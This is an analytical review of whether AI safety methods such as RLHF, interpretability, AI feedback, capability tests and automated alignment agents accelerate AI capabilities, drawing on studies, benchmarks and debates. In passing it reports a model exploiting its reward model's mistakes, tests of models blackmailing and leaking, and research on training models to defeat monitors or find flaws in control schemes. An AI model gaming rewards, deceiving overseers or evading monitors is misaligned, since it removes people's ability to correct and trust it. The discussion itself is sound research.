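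They also measure one particular effect, how much publicity and money sped up the whole field. A hidden programme would benefit from that, but it could also use RLHF on its own models. For such a programme, RLHF should be compared with the best alternative it would otherwise have used.

### Whether supervised training would have done as well

In OpenAI's own experiment, contractors preferred InstructGPT, which was trained with RLHF, to the model with supervised training alone in 73% of comparisons. But the supervised model had learned from only about 13,000 prompts, while RLHF added tens of thousands more and much more human judgement. The comparison does not show how well supervised training would have done if all of this effort had gone into better examples. The quality of the examples clearly mattered, because GPT-3 models trained on about a million examples from public collections did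 worse than the one trained on OpenAI's small set.

Christiano saw only modest differences between two later versions of GPT-3. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with full reinforcement learning. Comparing them seemed to be a cleaner test, but text-davinci-002 had already benefited from human ratings, and OpenAI may have changed other things between the two versions, including the pretraining data.

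Habryka found stronger support in February 2023, when Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing. The chatbot, known internally as Sydney, was rude and aggressive towards some users. *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT* relays the writer Gwern Branwen's speculation that Microsoft had licensed an advanced OpenAI model without RLHF and released it in a hurry. Branwen later reported confirmation that Sydney was a version of GPT-4 without RLHF. Habryka concluded that RLHF had determined whether a company could sell such a product.

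Sydney has serious weaknesses as an experiment. It differed from ChatGPT in its underlying model, its training data and its access to the web. Search results went straight into its prompt, and some users planted pages for it to find. Its answers were also repetitive in a way that those of text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA were not. Neither of those models had gone through full RLHF, so the repetition suggests that Microsoft had done the supervised training badly. Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive, said that Sydney had run for a year in several markets, mostly India and Indonesia, without complaints of this type.

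Even if Sydney shows how valuable RLHF was to Microsoft, a hidden programme might value it less. One participant in the discussion suggested that RLHF improves a model's good answers only modestly but does more to reduce how often it gives bad ones. A chatbot that insults customers is a commercial problem for a company, but a hidden programme with a few dozen trained users can tolerate occasional bad behaviour as long as the system does the work.

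*LIMA* (2023), published a few months later, supports Christiano. Zhou and colleagues at Meta trained a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without RLHF. People judged its answers as good as or better than those of text-davinci-003 in 65% of cases, and those of GPT-4 in 43%. The result shows that by mid-2023 a team with a good base model could build a useful assistant without RLHF. However, the underlying model was newer than GPT-3 and had been trained on far more text, so the result does not isolate the effect of the training method.

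This evidence suggests that RLHF was a real improvement on supervised training, particularly in reliability, but that supervised training would have provided much of the benefit. The strong form of Habryka's claim that ChatGPT depended on RLHF is therefore hard to defend. Christiano's claim that the difference was small fits the quality of ordinary answers better than it fits how models behave when hostile users put pressure on them.

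### Interpretability and the search for longer memory

Interpretability is the study of how AI models work internally. Its defenders have often said that it has almost no effect on capability. In one online debate, a sceptic asked for a single important advance that it had decisively influenced. The usual answer is two model designs, H3 (short for "Hungry Hungry Hippos") and Hyena.

Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compare every fragment of a text with the others. The computation this requires grows with the square of the text's length, so a text ten times as long takes a hundred times as much computation. H3 largely replaces attention with a state space model, which reads a text in order and carries forward a compressed summary. For a text of length *N*, the computation grows roughly as *N* log *N*, so going from 1,000 fragments to 10,000 takes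 about 13 times as much.

Earlier state space models were poor at recalling details. The H3 team studied this weakness with a test called associative recall, in which a model sees pairs of symbols and must later match one symbol to its partner. To explain how attention solves the test, they drew on Anthropic's research into induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. They designed a layer that could do something similar.

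*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about the two designs, quotes the passages in which their papers credit interpretability research. The H3 paper describes its sketch of an attention model as "inspired by" the induction heads study, and the Hyena paper credits interpretability researchers with work without which it "would not have been possible". According to the post, however, the designs will probably not bring advanced AI much closer. A commenter adds that other researchers had credited interpretability for earlier advances, but that, to the commenter's knowledge, none of those advances had contributed to the best models.

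That judgement was reasonable in 2023 but now needs qualification. H3 and Hyena did not displace the transformer, but Mamba, a state space model published in December 2023, adapted the H3 design, and one of its two authors had also worked on H3. AI21's Jamba and Nvidia's Nemotron-H later combined Mamba layers with attention. Ideas from H3 have thus reached widely available models, though mostly as a way to process long texts more efficiently. The leading closed developers do not publish their architectures, so it is unclear whether their models use these ideas.

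Interpretability contributed less to this chain than the citations suggest. Researchers were already developing state space models to handle long sequences, and tests of associative recall existed before the work on induction heads. Anthropic's study helped explain why attention passed a test that its rivals failed, but the H3 team might have found the weakness by comparing scores. Warm acknowledgements are weak evidence that researchers needed a paper, even if they are good evidence that it influenced them.

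The risk is still not negligible. The same commenter points out that so few new designs survive that we learn little from each failure, while a single success could have a very large effect. A few years without a success are therefore compatible with a substantial average effect in the long run.

### Rewarding each step of an argument

Another safety idea is to judge the steps a model takes to reach its answer. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023), an OpenAI paper, compared two reward models for mathematics. One learned only from whether each solution's final answer was right, and the other from about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps, which OpenAI published. The researchers generated up to 1,860 solutions to each problem and had each reward model choose the best. The reward model trained on individual steps chose a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared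 with 72.4% for the other.

The paper gives an explicit safety motive. Rewarding steps that people approve of encourages a model to reason in ways they endorse, while rewarding only the final answer may encourage it to reach that answer by any means. Lightman and colleagues called the result a negative alignment tax and hoped it would lead others to adopt the method.

Public evidence does not establish that rewarding individual reasoning steps led to reasoning models, which became central to AI progress from late 2024. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it used this method to train o1, its first such model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had tried the method while developing its R1 model. It gave up because steps were hard to define and judge, and the model learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. For mathematics and programming, DeepSeek instead used automatic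 checks of final answers.

DeepSeek's method, the best-documented way to build a strong reasoning model, thus used the approach that Lightman and colleagues had hoped to improve on. Their work may still have helped OpenAI internally, or encouraged others to invest in mathematical reasoning. But a hidden programme could have followed DeepSeek's published account without using the Lightman team's method or data.

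### Letting AI systems do the judging

Training on AI feedback has a much clearer record of adoption. Anthropic developed Constitutional AI to make assistants harmless, but developers can use the same technique for other purposes, such as having a model judge which of two essays is clearer.

DeepSeek used it in this wider way. In the technical report on its V3 model, published in December 2024, the company says it applied "the constitutional AI approach", using V3's own votes as feedback on questions whose answers can't be checked automatically. It reports that this significantly improved the model in subjective evaluations. Every step is better documented here than in the other cases, because a competitor in another country names the safety method, describes using it in a leading open-weight model and credits it with better performance.

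It is harder to judge how much capability AI feedback added. The alternative was to pay people for the same judgements, as Meta did for Llama 2-Chat, so AI feedback mainly saves money and time. That saving matters most to a developer who cannot easily hire thousands of contractors. Secrecy makes hiring them harder, so a hidden programme might gain more from AI feedback than an ordinary company would. The programme would need a model that is already good enough to make these judgements, but it can download one.

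### Dangerous-capability tests and AutoGPT

Safety researchers also test whether models could do harm, and a good test may show other people how to get a model to do more. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself without human help. The testers ran it in a simple loop that let it reason, run programs and hand tasks to copies of itself. They found it ineffective at replicating on its own. OpenAI described the test in a public safety document.

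About two weeks after GPT-4's release, a developer published AutoGPT, a program that runs the model in a similar loop and lets it set its own subtasks. It drew a great deal of attention. A participant in an online discussion among safety researchers later suggested that the document had inspired AutoGPT, but cited no record of this. The same person thought the document had probably sped up development by no more than a few weeks, because many others were building similar programs. LangChain, a popular toolkit for connecting language models to other software, had been available since October 2022.

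AI agents that work in such loops are now ordinary products, so the general design certainly reached the frontier. AutoGPT was unreliable and often repeated the same steps without making progress. Later agents worked better largely because developers had trained the models for long tasks. This is the weakest of the cases because the claim about inspiration is second-hand and there are several earlier examples of the same design.

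### Automated alignment researchers

A more recent case is a tool that could be used for much more than its intended purpose. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked whether AI agents could do alignment research themselves. They chose ten faults that existing tests can measure, including deception, flattery and unsafe responses to disguised requests.

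Four agents survey the published research on a fault. Five others, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then work on it in parallel. Each proposes a training method and writes a short paper about it before seeing any results. A monitor checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. Each agent then trains a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scores the result. The agents share their findings and start again, continuing for up to 48 hours.

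For each test, the score is the fraction of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(*score* − *baseline*) / (*optimum* − *baseline*)

The agents try to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which rewards methods that help on every test. If a method closes 40% of the gap on one test and 10% on another, its score is √(0.4 × 0.1), or 20%. If it closes 50% of the gap on one test and none on the other, its score is zero. A separate check rejects methods that clearly reduce performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

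The agents' best methods reduced all ten faults, including on tests the agents had never seen, and most of the gains carried over to larger models. On all seven faults for which there were human proposals, the agents also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winning method was the best of about 150. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no measurable difference.

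In the experiments, neither imitation nor preference training worked best on every problem. To reduce flattery, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model to imitate its own better answers, while 95% of those for power-seeking used comparisons between answers, mostly through direct preference optimisation. For two other faults, the agents switched from imitation to comparisons once comparisons worked better. A programme that knew only one of these approaches would therefore do worse on some problems.

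Chen and colleagues do not claim that their methods improve general capability, and their check only tests for losses. The system that found the methods is easier to apply to other goals, because its basic loop works with any test that a computer can score. The code is public, so someone could replace the safety tests with programming problems, keep the forum and the literature survey, and tell the agents to improve the new score. At the reported price of about $4 an hour per agent, running five agents for 48 hours would cost roughly $960, plus the cost of the chips for training.

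The paper also gives some indication of which parts to copy. In experiments on flattery, removing the shared forum lowered the improvement from 23.3% to 17.1%, and removing the literature survey lowered it from 29.4% to 20.7%. Removing internet access made no detectable difference, which matters for a programme that keeps its computers offline. Each figure comes from a single run, so these results are suggestive at best.

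A further experiment used models closer to the frontier. The slightly less capable Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Using about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. A group that stole an unfinished model might use a similar process to make it more dependable. But the score covers only ten faults. The early version had also already received some supervised alignment training, so a raw base model could need much more work.

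There is no evidence yet that anyone has used this system for capability research, or that leading developers would need it. They already use AI agents in their own research, and an automated loop of proposing, testing and revising is not a difficult idea. A smaller group that wants a working example to adapt would be most likely to benefit.

Such a group might benefit more from it than safety researchers do. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that important parts of alignment research have no clear measure of success, so automated work could contain serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such tasks. Like Cotton-Barratt, they warn that alignment may fall behind because progress on capability is easier to measure. Some faults may appear only after a model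 has worked for days.

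## Whether safety scores rise with general capability

Some researchers have compared safety scores with general capability across many models, because case histories cannot show how often safety methods make AI more capable. If the models with the best safety scores are usually also the most capable, progress in safety may be hard to separate from progress in capability.

### Reporting two measures instead of one

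Hendrycks and Mazeika, who want safety researchers to measure both safety and general capability, suggest a common indicator for the second, such as accuracy on ImageNet or the score in Atari games. Invented scores for their models A, B and C show why the safety measure is not enough:

| Model | Safety | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| A (starting point) | 60 | 70 |
| B | 70 | 70 |
| C | 70 | 80 |

A paper that reported only safety would rate B and C as equally good. But suppose each extra point of capability in ordinary models brings one extra point of safety. Developers would then have reached C's safety score anyway by building a more capable model. Only B is safer than expected for its capability, so only B improves what Hendrycks and Mazeika call the balance between safety and capability. They also call this balance a ratio, but loosely, since the two scores have no common unit.

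They illustrate the idea with anomaly detection, in which a model flags inputs unlike those it was trained on. More accurate image models tend to do this better by default. But some methods improve detection without making the model much more accurate.

Capability research can also help safety. Pretraining makes models more robust as well as more accurate, and an agent that understands its surroundings better may cause less accidental damage. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore describe the effect of capability on safety as mixed. They ask only that safety research improve safety by more than ordinary progress in capabilities would have.

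### The *Safetywashing* study

Two years later, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), including Hendrycks and Mazeika, looked for the same relationship in dozens of language models. They called their paper *Safetywashing*, their word for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

They first gave each model a single capability score. They collected its results on 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled each test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. If *B* is the table of rescaled results and PC<sub>1</sub> the list of weights, the score of model *i* is

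capability score<sub>*i*</sub> = (*B* · PC<sub>1</sub>)<sub>*i*</sub>

This one number accounted for 70.8% of the variation among 26 chat models and 78.3% among 27 base models. Among the chat models, scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

The next step was to rank the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with every benchmark arranged so that higher means safer. Spearman's correlation compares the two rankings:

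*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 100% if the rankings agree completely and −100% if one reverses the other. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low. They also calculated correlations with training compute for the models whose compute they could estimate.

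| What the benchmark measures | Benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Alignment with human preferences | LMSYS Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Knowledge of moral norms | ETHICS | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| Social bias | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% | 2.8% |
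| Resistance to human-written jailbreaks | HarmBench | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Avoiding sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | Sycophancy | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% | −91.1% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability. The alignment results are unsurprising because users prefer smarter models. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and a model that knows more repeats fewer of them.

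More capable models were more sycophantic and knew more about weapons. The correlations between capability and safety scores were −81.1% for chemical weapons and −86.0% for cyberattacks. The weapons result follows almost directly from the design of the test, which asks questions about hazardous subjects and counts correct answers against the model. The result still matters for hostile actors, because it suggests that general progress increases dangerous knowledge unless developers remove or block it.

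How closely calibration tracked accuracy depended on the measure used. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Across chat models, one common measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another, the root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. The correlations differ because the Brier score adds to the calibration error the average of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that an answer is correct at a given level of confidence.

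Suppose one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, while another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the extra term is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the second. Lower is better, so the more accurate model appears better calibrated. Ren and colleagues note that the Brier score can still be useful for comparing calibration methods on a single model, but it is misleading when the models differ in accuracy.

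The "around half" figure describes the benchmarks the paper chose, not safety research as a whole. The paper left out transparency and several other areas because they had no well-established benchmarks. The sample is also small. With 26 unrelated models, chance produces correlations with a standard deviation of about 1/√25, or 20%, so many of the low figures are hard to distinguish from zero. Eight of the models were also related, since they were Qwen 1.5 models of different sizes. All 26 were open-weight models that are now far behind the frontier.

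### Later tests

More recent studies have mostly tested models' behaviour rather than their knowledge, and have found weaker links with capability. None of those described here repeats the full 2024 analysis, so they neither replicate nor refute it. These studies report correlations as decimals, so 0.40 means the same as 40%.

*PropensityBench* (2025) measures how inclined models are to take unsafe actions in areas such as cybersecurity. It reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked near the top for ability but was among the models most inclined to act unsafely, while Claude 4 Sonnet also ranked high and did much better on safety.

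A safety score can also mix good judgement with inability. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tested eight models that operate a phone. General ability correlated strongly with whether a model took any relevant action at a risky moment (0.906), but only weakly with whether that action was safe (0.239). Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 completed similar shares of ordinary tasks (53.0% and 52.8%), but when they acted at risky moments, Claude chose safely 88.0% of the time and MobileAgent 31.4%. A model that fails to act can look safe until a more capable version manages to act. According to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), evaluators may judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-2 could not help design a weapon.

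Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, came closest to a follow-up. They tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 and measured capability with two knowledge tests. More capable models tended to do better at ordinary tasks (a correlation of +0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). When the researchers expanded the second comparison from 21 models to 40, the correlation was −0.16, but the uncertainty was large enough that it may not have changed. Among models from the same developer, some correlations between capability and safety were positive and others negative, and they averaged near zero.

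Their work also shows that small samples can mislead. In an early set of seven models, two safety benchmarks appeared to conflict, with a correlation of −0.64, but across 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When they drew groups of seven at random from those 18, a quarter of the groups showed a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other.

Comparing models from the same company removes some of the differences between developers. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's actual lives, includes several such comparisons. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Gemini 3 Flash by 0.61 points on capability but by only 0.11 on avoiding harm. The models in each pair still differ in size, data and training, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect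 of any one method.

### What a correlation across models leaves open

All these correlations compare finished models, so they do not measure what happens to a given model when someone applies a safety method to it. Two invented sets of four models show how much a correlation across models can differ from the effect of a safety method on each model.

| Model | Capability | Safety, when the scores rise together | Safety, when the scores are unrelated |
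|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| Q | 40 | 50 | 80 |
| R | 60 | 70 | 50 |
| S | 80 | 90 | 70 |

If models with higher capability scores always have higher safety scores, the rank correlation between the two is 100%. If researchers then applied a method that added 5 points to every model's safety score and left capability unchanged, the ranking would stay the same, so the correlation would still be 100% even though the method has no capability externality.

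When the scores are unrelated, the squared differences in rank add up to 10, and the correlation is 1 − 60/60 = 0. If a different method adds 5 points of safety and 10 points of capability to every model, the correlation remains zero, even though the method has made every model considerably more capable.

A high correlation may even suggest that safety research contributed little. On several benchmarks, safety scores correlate with training compute about as closely as they do with capability, which fits the simple explanation that larger training runs improve both scores. If so, a hidden programme could raise its TruthfulQA score by training a bigger model, without using any safety research. But researchers who set out to raise such a score may find that the easiest way is to make the model more capable. This is the danger Ren and colleagues had in mind, and it depends on which methods researchers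 choose.

The direct way to test how a method affects safety and capability is to measure both in the same model before and after applying it. The alignment-tax studies described earlier did this for safety training, and their results vary too much by method to be replaced by a single correlation between safety and capability scores.

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, point out that making a model state fewer falsehoods reduces harm from incompetence but may also make a misaligned system better at deceiving its overseers. They ask, as an open question, how often work against such errors also increases the abilities a model would need to scheme. For some common safety goals, this has not yet been tested directly.

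### Following papers into patents and code

Researchers have also looked for influence by tracing citations. In *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development*, Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024) traced 1,747 papers from 2015 to 2022 into US patents and repositories, the online folders where programmers share code. They selected the papers by using a language model to compare about 175,000 abstracts with keywords on responsible AI and keeping roughly the closest 1%, so the number of papers depends on their cut-off and doesn't measure the size of the field.

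| Topic | Papers | In patents | In code repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 557 | 27 (4.8%) | 264 (47.4%) |
| Privacy | 538 | 40 (7.4%) | 283 (52.6%) |
| Accountability | 318 | 9 (2.8%) | 132 (41.5%) |
| Explainability | 219 | 12 (5.5%) | 121 (55.3%) |
| Sustainability | 115 | 9 (7.8%) | 60 (52.2%) |
| All | 1,747 | 97 (5.6%) | 860 (49.2%) |

The few papers that reached patents were unusually prominent, receiving about 37% of all academic citations to the sample. Papers took about a year on average to reach a repository and more than eight years to reach a patent. The patent figure is unreliable because the data end in 2022, when the oldest papers had been out for at most eight years.

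The share of papers linked to repositories probably overstates reuse. Septiandri and colleagues had added about 58,000 papers to their collection because they had public code. The typical paper with code was linked to only one repository, which may be its authors' own.

Even real reuse need not make AI more capable. A bank might use a privacy method to protect customer records, for instance, without its models predicting any better. Septiandri and colleagues did not record why patents cite papers, and an inventor may cite one only as background. One of the cited papers, for example, examines the energy costs of training language models. Most of their topics are also not closely related to alignment, with explainability the closest. Their method also misses some influence, since a hidden programme that copies a technique will not publish its code or apply for a patent.

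### What safety researchers thought

In 2023, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, planned to pay for better measurements of what language models can do in practice. The programme officer in charge expected this to make very capable AI arrive somewhat sooner. Good tests might reveal commercial uses, attract investment or help developers improve their models faster. They might also convince people that powerful AI was near, and allow rules that take effect once a model reaches a dangerous level of capability.

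Before going ahead, the officer asked 47 relatively senior people who worked full-time on existential risk from AI whether the plan would do more good than harm. The officer wanted to avoid the "unilateralist's curse", in which the most optimistic member of a group acts alone on a plan that most of the others consider harmful.

| Answer | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Positive or leaning positive | 25 |
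| No idea | 4 |
| Leaning negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Of the 47 people asked, 30 replied and 25 were in favour, which would be a majority even if all 17 who did not reply had been opposed. But many were not certain, and 11 said their first instinct was that the question was complicated or that they felt torn. Oliver Habryka, who had argued that RLHF greatly accelerated AI, leaned positive provided the money did not pay for large training runs. Nate Soares, who had no idea whether the plan would help, worried that tests would create a false sense of security.

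The funder chose the respondents, and the survey was not anonymous. Some respondents may have hoped for grants from the funder, which could have discouraged criticism. One critic argued that an independent party should have run the survey.

The result is reasonable evidence that informed people did not want to stop this project, but not that the project would leave capabilities unchanged. Respondents were asked to weigh benefits against drawbacks, so someone who expected the tests to speed up AI by several months could still answer "positive". The survey had no question about the size of the speed-up.

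## Whether others would have found the methods anyway

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) argues that the side effects of safety research should normally account for a small part of progress in AI capabilities. Far fewer people work on safety than on capabilities, safety researchers are not trying to speed AI up, and each additional person in a crowded field adds less than the last.

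### The argument from small numbers

In a related online exchange, a commenter, apparently Christiano again, estimates that if a tenth of researchers worked on safety and ignored side effects, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. The commenter adds that even 10% more people working directly on capabilities would speed it up by only about 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and progress also depends on computing power.

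The second figure is enough to build a simple model. Suppose progress is proportional to *L*<sup>*α*</sup>, where *L* is the research effort that goes into capabilities. An extra 10% of effort yields 3% more progress if 1.1<sup>*α*</sup> = 1.03, which gives *α* = ln 1.03 / ln 1.1 ≈ 0.31. Now let *x* be the amount that an average safety researcher contributes to capabilities by accident, as a fraction of what a capabilities researcher contributes on purpose. The speed-up from all safety researchers together is

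(1 + 0.1*x*)<sup>0.31</sup> − 1

| Accidental contribution (*x*) | Speed-up of the whole field | Time saved on ten years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.3% | 11 days |
| One third | 1.0% | 37 days |
| Equal to a capabilities researcher | 3.0% | 106 days |
| Three times a capabilities researcher | 8.5% | 285 days |

The estimate of under 1% therefore assumes that safety researchers do less than a third as much for capabilities as people who work on them full-time. That seems right for most safety papers, but *x* is an average, and a handful of very influential methods could raise it a lot. Another participant in the exchange objected on these grounds, saying that some of the most valuable ideas in AI come from people who worry about safety, with human feedback as the prime example. The reply was that clever ideas have mattered less than the willingness to spend money on larger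 models. On this view, safety-minded people sped up AI mainly by training GPT-3 at OpenAI, which they did deliberately and not as a side effect of safety research.

The model also applies to the whole field. Safety work may make up more than a tenth of what a hidden programme can read, because leading companies keep many of their other methods secret.

### Small accelerations and shared excuses

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a reply by the AI safety company Conjecture, disputes the idea that somebody else would soon have done the same work. Few people do research at the cutting edge, and before ChatGPT they were under little commercial pressure, so others could take years to find even a simple idea. Conjecture's example is chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. A small circle of people around the text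 game AI Dungeon knew the trick for a few years before it became widely known. Companies then began training models to reason this way.

Conjecture makes a second, weaker objection, that because AI progress is in an exponential phase, a small push now could bring a catastrophe significantly closer. Exponential growth alone doesn't imply this. If a discovery moves the whole curve forward by a month, every level of capability arrives exactly one month early, even though the gap between the old and new curves keeps growing. That month could become a year only if early progress speeds up later progress, for example by attracting investment or automating research. Both effects exist, but nobody has measured how much they amplify the effect of a single method.

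Conjecture also warns that small accelerations would quickly add up if every alignment researcher excused their own. This does not change the estimate of under 1%, which already counts all safety researchers together, but it weakens the excuse that somebody else was about to publish anyway. Suppose two teams are each ready to publish the same method, and no third team would find it for another year. Either team can truthfully say that its own silence would change almost nothing, because the other would still publish. Yet the two teams are together responsible for the method arriving a year earlier.

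Christiano named John Schulman as a likely substitute for his own work on RLHF. He believed that Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who moved to language models after GPT-3, would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good. Oliver Habryka replied that Schulman also had safety motives, and that no rival laboratory except Anthropic had set up its own RLHF process by the time ChatGPT appeared. Schulman is a good substitute if only Christiano's work is missing, but he might have worked on something else if there had been no safety research at all.

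A critic of Christiano pointed out that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work on it did little good as well as little harm. The reply was that most research only makes things happen sooner and somewhat differently, so its benefits and harms both come from timing. *When is AI safety research harmful* similarly argues that highly theoretical safety research would probably not happen otherwise and so adds to the total, while empirical research has a smaller counterfactual impact.

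### Deliberately improving the skills that alignment needs

In 2026, safety researchers debated whether to advance some capabilities deliberately. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny had suggested speeding up the skills AI systems would need to take over alignment research, such as reasoning about messy conceptual questions, without raising general capability too much. They thought handing over this research would be safer while the systems were still fairly weak. Wei Dai had proposed something similar for strategic judgement, hoping that AI systems could help people arrange a pause in development.

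One critic replied that the same weaknesses in current models hold back both alignment research and ordinary AI development. These models reason poorly about vague questions and are unreliable where nobody can check the answer. A training technique aimed at philosophy might also work for other subjects. The critic's main precedent was the instruction "let's think step by step", which began as a way to get better answers from existing models and led to reasoning models. Faster AI progress would also hurt projects that mostly need time, such as negotiating a pause or developing ways to verify how much computing power a country uses.

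The critic also pointed out that supporters of such work make two claims that are hard to reconcile if the skills overlap heavily with AI development. They say that outsiders can make rapid progress on these skills because companies neglect them, but when asked about side effects, they say that companies have already made the easy gains.

A researcher who helped build a set of decision-theory problems for language models defended the work by arguing that improving one of a model's abilities may barely improve the others. For example, one of the last speakers of Ainu, an endangered language of northern Japan, could greatly improve a model's ability to debate ethics in that language while adding almost nothing to its ability to do so in English. Philosophy might be similar if researchers stick to unglamorous work, such as recording philosophers' discussions as training data or writing instructions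 for models that grade essays. General training techniques are a poor choice for outsiders anyway, because companies are already looking for them.

The same researcher saw a more serious danger in work on abilities that would help an AI system seize power but have little commercial use. Outsiders could account for a large share of progress on these abilities, whereas they can add little to skills such as programming and AI research because companies already push those so hard. The researcher's example was finding flaws in control schemes, the monitors and restrictions that developers use to contain a model they do not trust.

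Safety researchers are few, so their work adds little where thousands of other people are working on the same problem, but it adds the most where nobody else is. For example, a safety team might train a model to defeat monitors in order to improve the monitors. The wider field has no reason to develop that skill, so a hidden programme would have no other public source for it.

Both sides have offered more analogies than measurements. The critic offered to reconsider if shown a language model improving at one narrow skill through a method that did not carry over to other skills. The defender cited conversations with capabilities researchers, who say that training on one type of task usually generalises little at small scale. But the defender also accepted two exceptions, reasoning and instruction training, which are among the most important advances of recent years.

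### How often AI researchers make the same discovery

If several teams often find the same thing at about the same time, any one paper matters less. Fan Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, looked for such cases among 36,113 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025 to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences.

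Kim, Kojaku and Ahn had developed the method for other sciences. An algorithm takes many random walks through the network of citations between papers and learns two vectors, or lists of numbers, for each paper. The past vector represents the earlier work that the paper draws on, and the future vector represents the later work that builds on it. Two papers whose future vectors point in nearly the same direction have had a similar influence, as one would expect if they reported the same discovery. Huang measured this similarity by the cosine of the angle between the future vectors, which is 1 when the directions are identical, and kept pairs from the same year that scored at least 0.9.

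| Requirement | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| Same year, cosine of at least 0.9 | 483,809 |
| No author in common | 482,850 |
| At least three citations each from other ICLR papers | 334 |
| Both papers belong to an identifiable topic | 162 |
| Both papers belong to the same topic | 4 |

Huang checked the 162 pairs of papers, and 115 passed. To pass, neither paper could cite the other, and at least a fifth of the papers citing the less-cited one also had to cite the more-cited one. Huang concludes that simultaneous discoveries are about ten times rarer in AI than in physics.

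The count is less informative than it looks. Requiring three citations removed more than 99.9% of the remaining pairs, mostly because Huang counted only citations between ICLR papers, which are sparse. A network built from decades of physics journals has far more citations. The method is also poor at identifying shared discoveries. Huang describes one same-topic pair as the first that the procedure confirmed at ICLR, but one paper is about how robots fit objects together and the other presents a test of safe handling by robot hands. Finally, 71% of rejected submissions never reappeared in any indexed form, so a team that made the same discovery but was rejected at peer review would rarely leave a trace.

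One of Huang's explanations for the low number is that AI researchers post their papers online months before a conference. A second team that is close to the same result reads the first team's paper, cites it and moves on, so what would have been a simultaneous discovery in a slower field is recorded only as a citation. If so, the low number may understate how often others would have found the methods anyway.

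A short calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose other teams would find a given method at random times, at an average rate of *r* times a year. The average wait for a rediscovery is then 1/*r* years, and the chance of a rediscovery within *w* years is

1 − e<sup>−*rw*</sup>

Suppose researchers independently find a method at an average rate of two a year, so the average wait is six months. If a new result takes a year to reach other researchers, as it might in a field with slow journals, there is an 86% chance that somebody else finds it in the meantime. If everyone can read it within a month, the chance falls to 15%. Simultaneous discoveries would be almost six times rarer in the second field, even though both fields would have found the method equally soon without its first discoverer. Huang's result is therefore compatible with short waits as well as long ones.

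### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both made their discoveries in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The results stayed secret, so neither team could read about the other's work. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. They do not affect the newer US standards for encryption that can withstand quantum computers.

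The companies run such tests to learn what a model can do before release and to give defenders time. These were safety tests, and they produced knowledge that would be dangerous if misused. If either company had skipped its tests, the other's would still have revealed weaknesses, which suggests that neither company's testing added much on its own.

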